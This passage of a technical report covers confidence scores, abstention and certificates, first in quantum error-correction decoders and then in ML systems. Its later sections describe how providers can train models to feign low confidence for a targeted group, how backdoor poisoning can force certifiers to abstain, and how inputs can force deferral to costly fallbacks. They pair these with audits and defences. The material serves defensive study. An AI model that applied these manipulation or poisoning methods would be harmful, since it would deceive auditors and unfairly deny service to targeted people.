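Its main score is the swim distance, which is faster to compute than the complementary gap. The decoder groups detected errors into clusters. The swim distance is the length of the shortest path from one edge of the code to the other, counting only the parts outside clusters. A short distance means a few more faults could have changed the stored value.

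Let ρ be the share of windows whose score falls below the threshold. If windows are independent, a run of N windows finishes with probability (1 − ρ)^N:

| Windows in the run | Chance of finishing, ρ = 0.1% | Chance of finishing, ρ = 2.7 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9997% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% |
| 257,000 | About 10⁻¹¹² | 50% |

Rejecting 0.1% of windows cuts the average error probability per window by more than five orders of magnitude for a distance-13 code. That rejection rate suits short, repeatable jobs such as preparing a magic state. A long algorithm can tolerate only a few rejections per million windows, but even those can help.

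The paper's main example estimates the lowest energy of a 10 × 10 Hubbard model, which describes interacting electrons on a grid. Without confidence scores, the calculation needs a distance-21 code to keep the error rate near 0.83% per run, compared with 7.3% at distance 19. With a threshold that stops half the runs, the error rate among finished runs falls to between 0.52% and 0.77%.

The aborted runs stop after 44% of their length on average, so each finished run takes as much time as 1.44 full runs once the aborted ones are counted. In return, the smaller code needs about 18% fewer physical qubits. Another option is to finish every run and use its estimated error probability in the final statistical estimate. This takes only 25% more time, but requires a correct model of how errors affect the result.

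These figures come from emulated long runs, built by drawing independent windows from simulations of a distance-11 code, with the number of windows chosen to imitate distance 19. In a real decoder, neighbouring windows overlap. In a separate simulation, a flip of the stored value in one window made a flip in the next 15.5 times as likely, though the effect disappeared after that. Two flips cancel out, so this clustering need not make the whole run worse, but it does make the formulas for independent windows less reliable.

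Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Mitigation of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits with Soft Information*, propose stopping a run when the sum of its error probabilities so far exceeds a threshold. In their example of a circuit with 10,000 gates and an error rate of 5 in 100,000 per gate, rejecting 0.01% of outcomes at each gate lets 37% of runs finish and cuts the error rate tenfold. Correcting the remaining errors statistically then takes fewer repetitions, so the total number of runs, including rejected ones, falls by 55%. Their noise model leaves out measurement errors, so the reduction on real hardware could differ.

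They also say early stopping saves half of the computation on average, which is misleading. Their calculation shows that a rare abort saves half of the computation for that one run. If 1% of runs abort, the saving is about 0.5% of the total.

A stopping rule selects which runs finish, so the error rate among finished runs applies only to that rule. An operator who also discards finished runs with surprising results needs to estimate the error rate again.

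### Feigned uncertainty

Everything so far assumes that the issuer wants the record to be accurate, but some issuers may not. For example, a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants could make its model output low confidence for them, then send them to a slow manual review. This would attract less attention than refusing them openly.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model is easy to train. Training is normal except on the targeted group, where the model learns to give the right answer only slightly more probability than the others, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Its accuracy stays the same, so an accuracy test would not detect the change, but a confidence threshold of 0.7 would reject nearly everyone in the group.

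The manipulation does leave a trace, because answers with a confidence of 0.6 turn out to be right much more than 60% of the time. An auditor can look for this without seeing the model:

1. The provider commits to one model cryptographically, so it can't swap in another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference examples.
3. The provider runs the model on them and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the probabilities. Such a proof convinces the auditor of this without revealing the model.
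4. A further proof shows whether average confidence and accuracy differ by more than an agreed amount in any confidence bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The third step is not enough by itself. Rabanser and colleagues prove that a provider can always construct a network that behaves like the original but reports altered confidence in a chosen region. A proof that this network ran correctly would be valid even though the confidence was misleading.

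They tested the attack and the audit on several tasks:

| Task | Targeted share of the data | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Calibration error in the targeted bin | Proof time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.9% → 2.9% | 11% | 0.4 seconds |
| Income above $50,000 | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 9% | 0.7 seconds |
| Age group from a face | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 6.7% → 17.3% | 33% | 333 seconds |
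| Category of a small photograph | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 6.6% → 18.2% | 58% | Up to 333 seconds |

An audit with 1,000 examples would take about seven minutes for the loan model, but for the face model it would take almost four days and require exchanging 1.27 terabytes of data.

The last row probably makes detection look easier than it is. Changing the confidence of 1% of outputs can raise the ECE by at most two percentage points, but here it rose by more than eleven. The attack must therefore have disturbed other outputs too, unless the reference set contained far more of the targeted images. A more careful attacker could avoid these side effects, so it makes sense to check each bin separately, as the audit does.

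The audit can't detect manipulation of people missing from the reference set. It can also fail an honest provider whose model is badly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 targeted applicants and 100 others all have a confidence of 0.60. If the model is right for 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, the bin looks calibrated. An auditor should therefore repeat the test within groups. Even that won't catch a provider that collects less information about some people, because the model's low confidence for them would match its accuracy.

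Finally, the provider could pass the audit with one model and use another for real applicants. To prevent this, each live decision must come with a proof that refers to the audited model.

### Signatures and repeated attempts

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. This helps consumers reject forgeries and auditors hold the issuer responsible. The signature does not make the record true, because an issuer can also sign an incorrect confidence value.

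A signature does not reveal certificates that the issuer tried and failed to obtain. A decoder whose true risk is just above the target has up to a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the issuer tries 20 independent calibration sets and publishes the best result, that chance rises to as much as 64%. The issuer can rule out such selection by registering the decoder, threshold and calibration plan with an outside party before collecting the labels.

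### Inputs made to force abstention

An outsider can also abuse abstention. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that answer only if they can certify a stability radius. An attacker who adds marked images to the training data can make certification fail whenever the mark appears later. Poisoning 1% of the data cut the certified share by up to 95 percentage points.

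Normal tests would not reveal the attack. In one experiment with handwritten digits and brightness changes of up to 2% per pixel, the network's certified share stayed at 97% on ordinary images but fell to 34% on marked ones. The attack doesn't always work. When the network was trained and tested for changes of up to 5%, the certified share on marked images fell by only one point.

Each abstention passes work to the fallback. If the main decoder takes time t₁ per input, the fallback takes t₂ and the abstention rate is a, the average time per input is t₁ + a × t₂. With a decoder that takes a millisecond and a fallback that takes a second, the average is 21 milliseconds at an abstention rate of 2% and 951 milliseconds at 95%. At the higher rate, a fallback built for 2% of the traffic receives almost 50 times its planned load.

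Users may also have an incentive to trigger the fallback. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered images to lower a cheap model's confidence, which sent nearly all of them to an expensive model. The answers generally became more accurate, so a monitor that tracks only errors would have raised no alarm as costs rose. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes two other motives. An attacker might send queries to a less accurate expert to cause mistakes, or to an accomplice who earns money from each one.

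Operators should monitor the abstention rate for each source of inputs and decide in advance what to do when the fallback is full. If they release the withheld answers at that point, an attacker could switch off abstention by filling the fallback.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

None of the fields in the example record protects against corrupted training data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes learners that attach a certificate to each answer, guaranteeing that it is right if the true rule belongs to a known class and an attacker has corrupted no more than a stated share of the training set.

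Suppose the training set contains the measurements 1 to 10, with 1 to 5 labelled 0 and 6 to 10 labelled 1. The true label is 1 above some unknown threshold and 0 below it. A new measurement of 8.5 should be labelled 1. If its true label were 0, the threshold would be above 8.5, and the training labels of 6, 7 and 8 would all be wrong. The label 1 is therefore certain to be right if the attacker corrupted at most two of the ten examples.

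The attacker can still remove the certificate by making the learner abstain. For example, changing the labels of 7 and 8 to 0 leaves two explanations that each conflict with one label and give opposite answers for 8.5. But the attacker cannot obtain a false certificate without exceeding the stated limit.

This certificate is useless for a flexible model such as a large neural network, because some rule always fits the training data perfectly and gives the opposite answer to a new input. Blum and Saless (2024) therefore also consider the complexity of the rule in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*. For a given number of corrupted examples, their learner reports the complexity of the simplest rule that supports its answer and of the simplest rule that contradicts it.

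In the example, let complexity be the number of times a rule's answer changes as the measurement increases. If no examples are corrupted, a rule with one change gives the answer 1 at 8.5, and a rule that gives a different answer there needs at least three changes. If two examples are corrupted, a rule with two changes can give a different answer. A user who is confident that the true rule changes only once can accept the answer 1 in both cases.

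The general method is impractical for large networks because it has to solve a new training problem for each input, although Blum and Saless found faster methods for some simple classes. Like Kalai and Kanade's bound, the general method also assumes that each input has only one right answer. When no rule in the class is perfect, a certified answer can be wrong, but Balcan and colleagues guarantee that this happens only if every low-error rule in the class is wrong too.

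### A checklist for an auditor

1. Rerun the named version of the decoder on a sample of stored inputs and check that the records match.
2. Ask for every certification attempt, including failures, and for evidence that the issuer fixed the score and threshold before seeing the labels.
3. Recalculate each bound from the number of answers and errors. Check whether it covers all inputs or only answered ones, and whether it includes answers from the fallback.
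4. Label a random sample of current inputs, including some that the decoder withheld. Compare confidence with accuracy, and abstention rates with each other, separately for each group that could be a target.
5. Search for changes smaller than the stability radius that alter the answer. One success disproves an exact radius, while a radius with a failure probability requires a count over many inputs.
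6. Trace the outputs to their final users and look for later filtering, retries or selection that the certificate doesn't cover.
7. Simulate a drift alarm and an expired certificate, and confirm that the system stops issuing the old bound.
8. Send the fallback as much traffic as it would receive if the decoder abstained on everything.
9. Find out who could have added or changed training and calibration examples, and how many such changes the certificates can tolerate.
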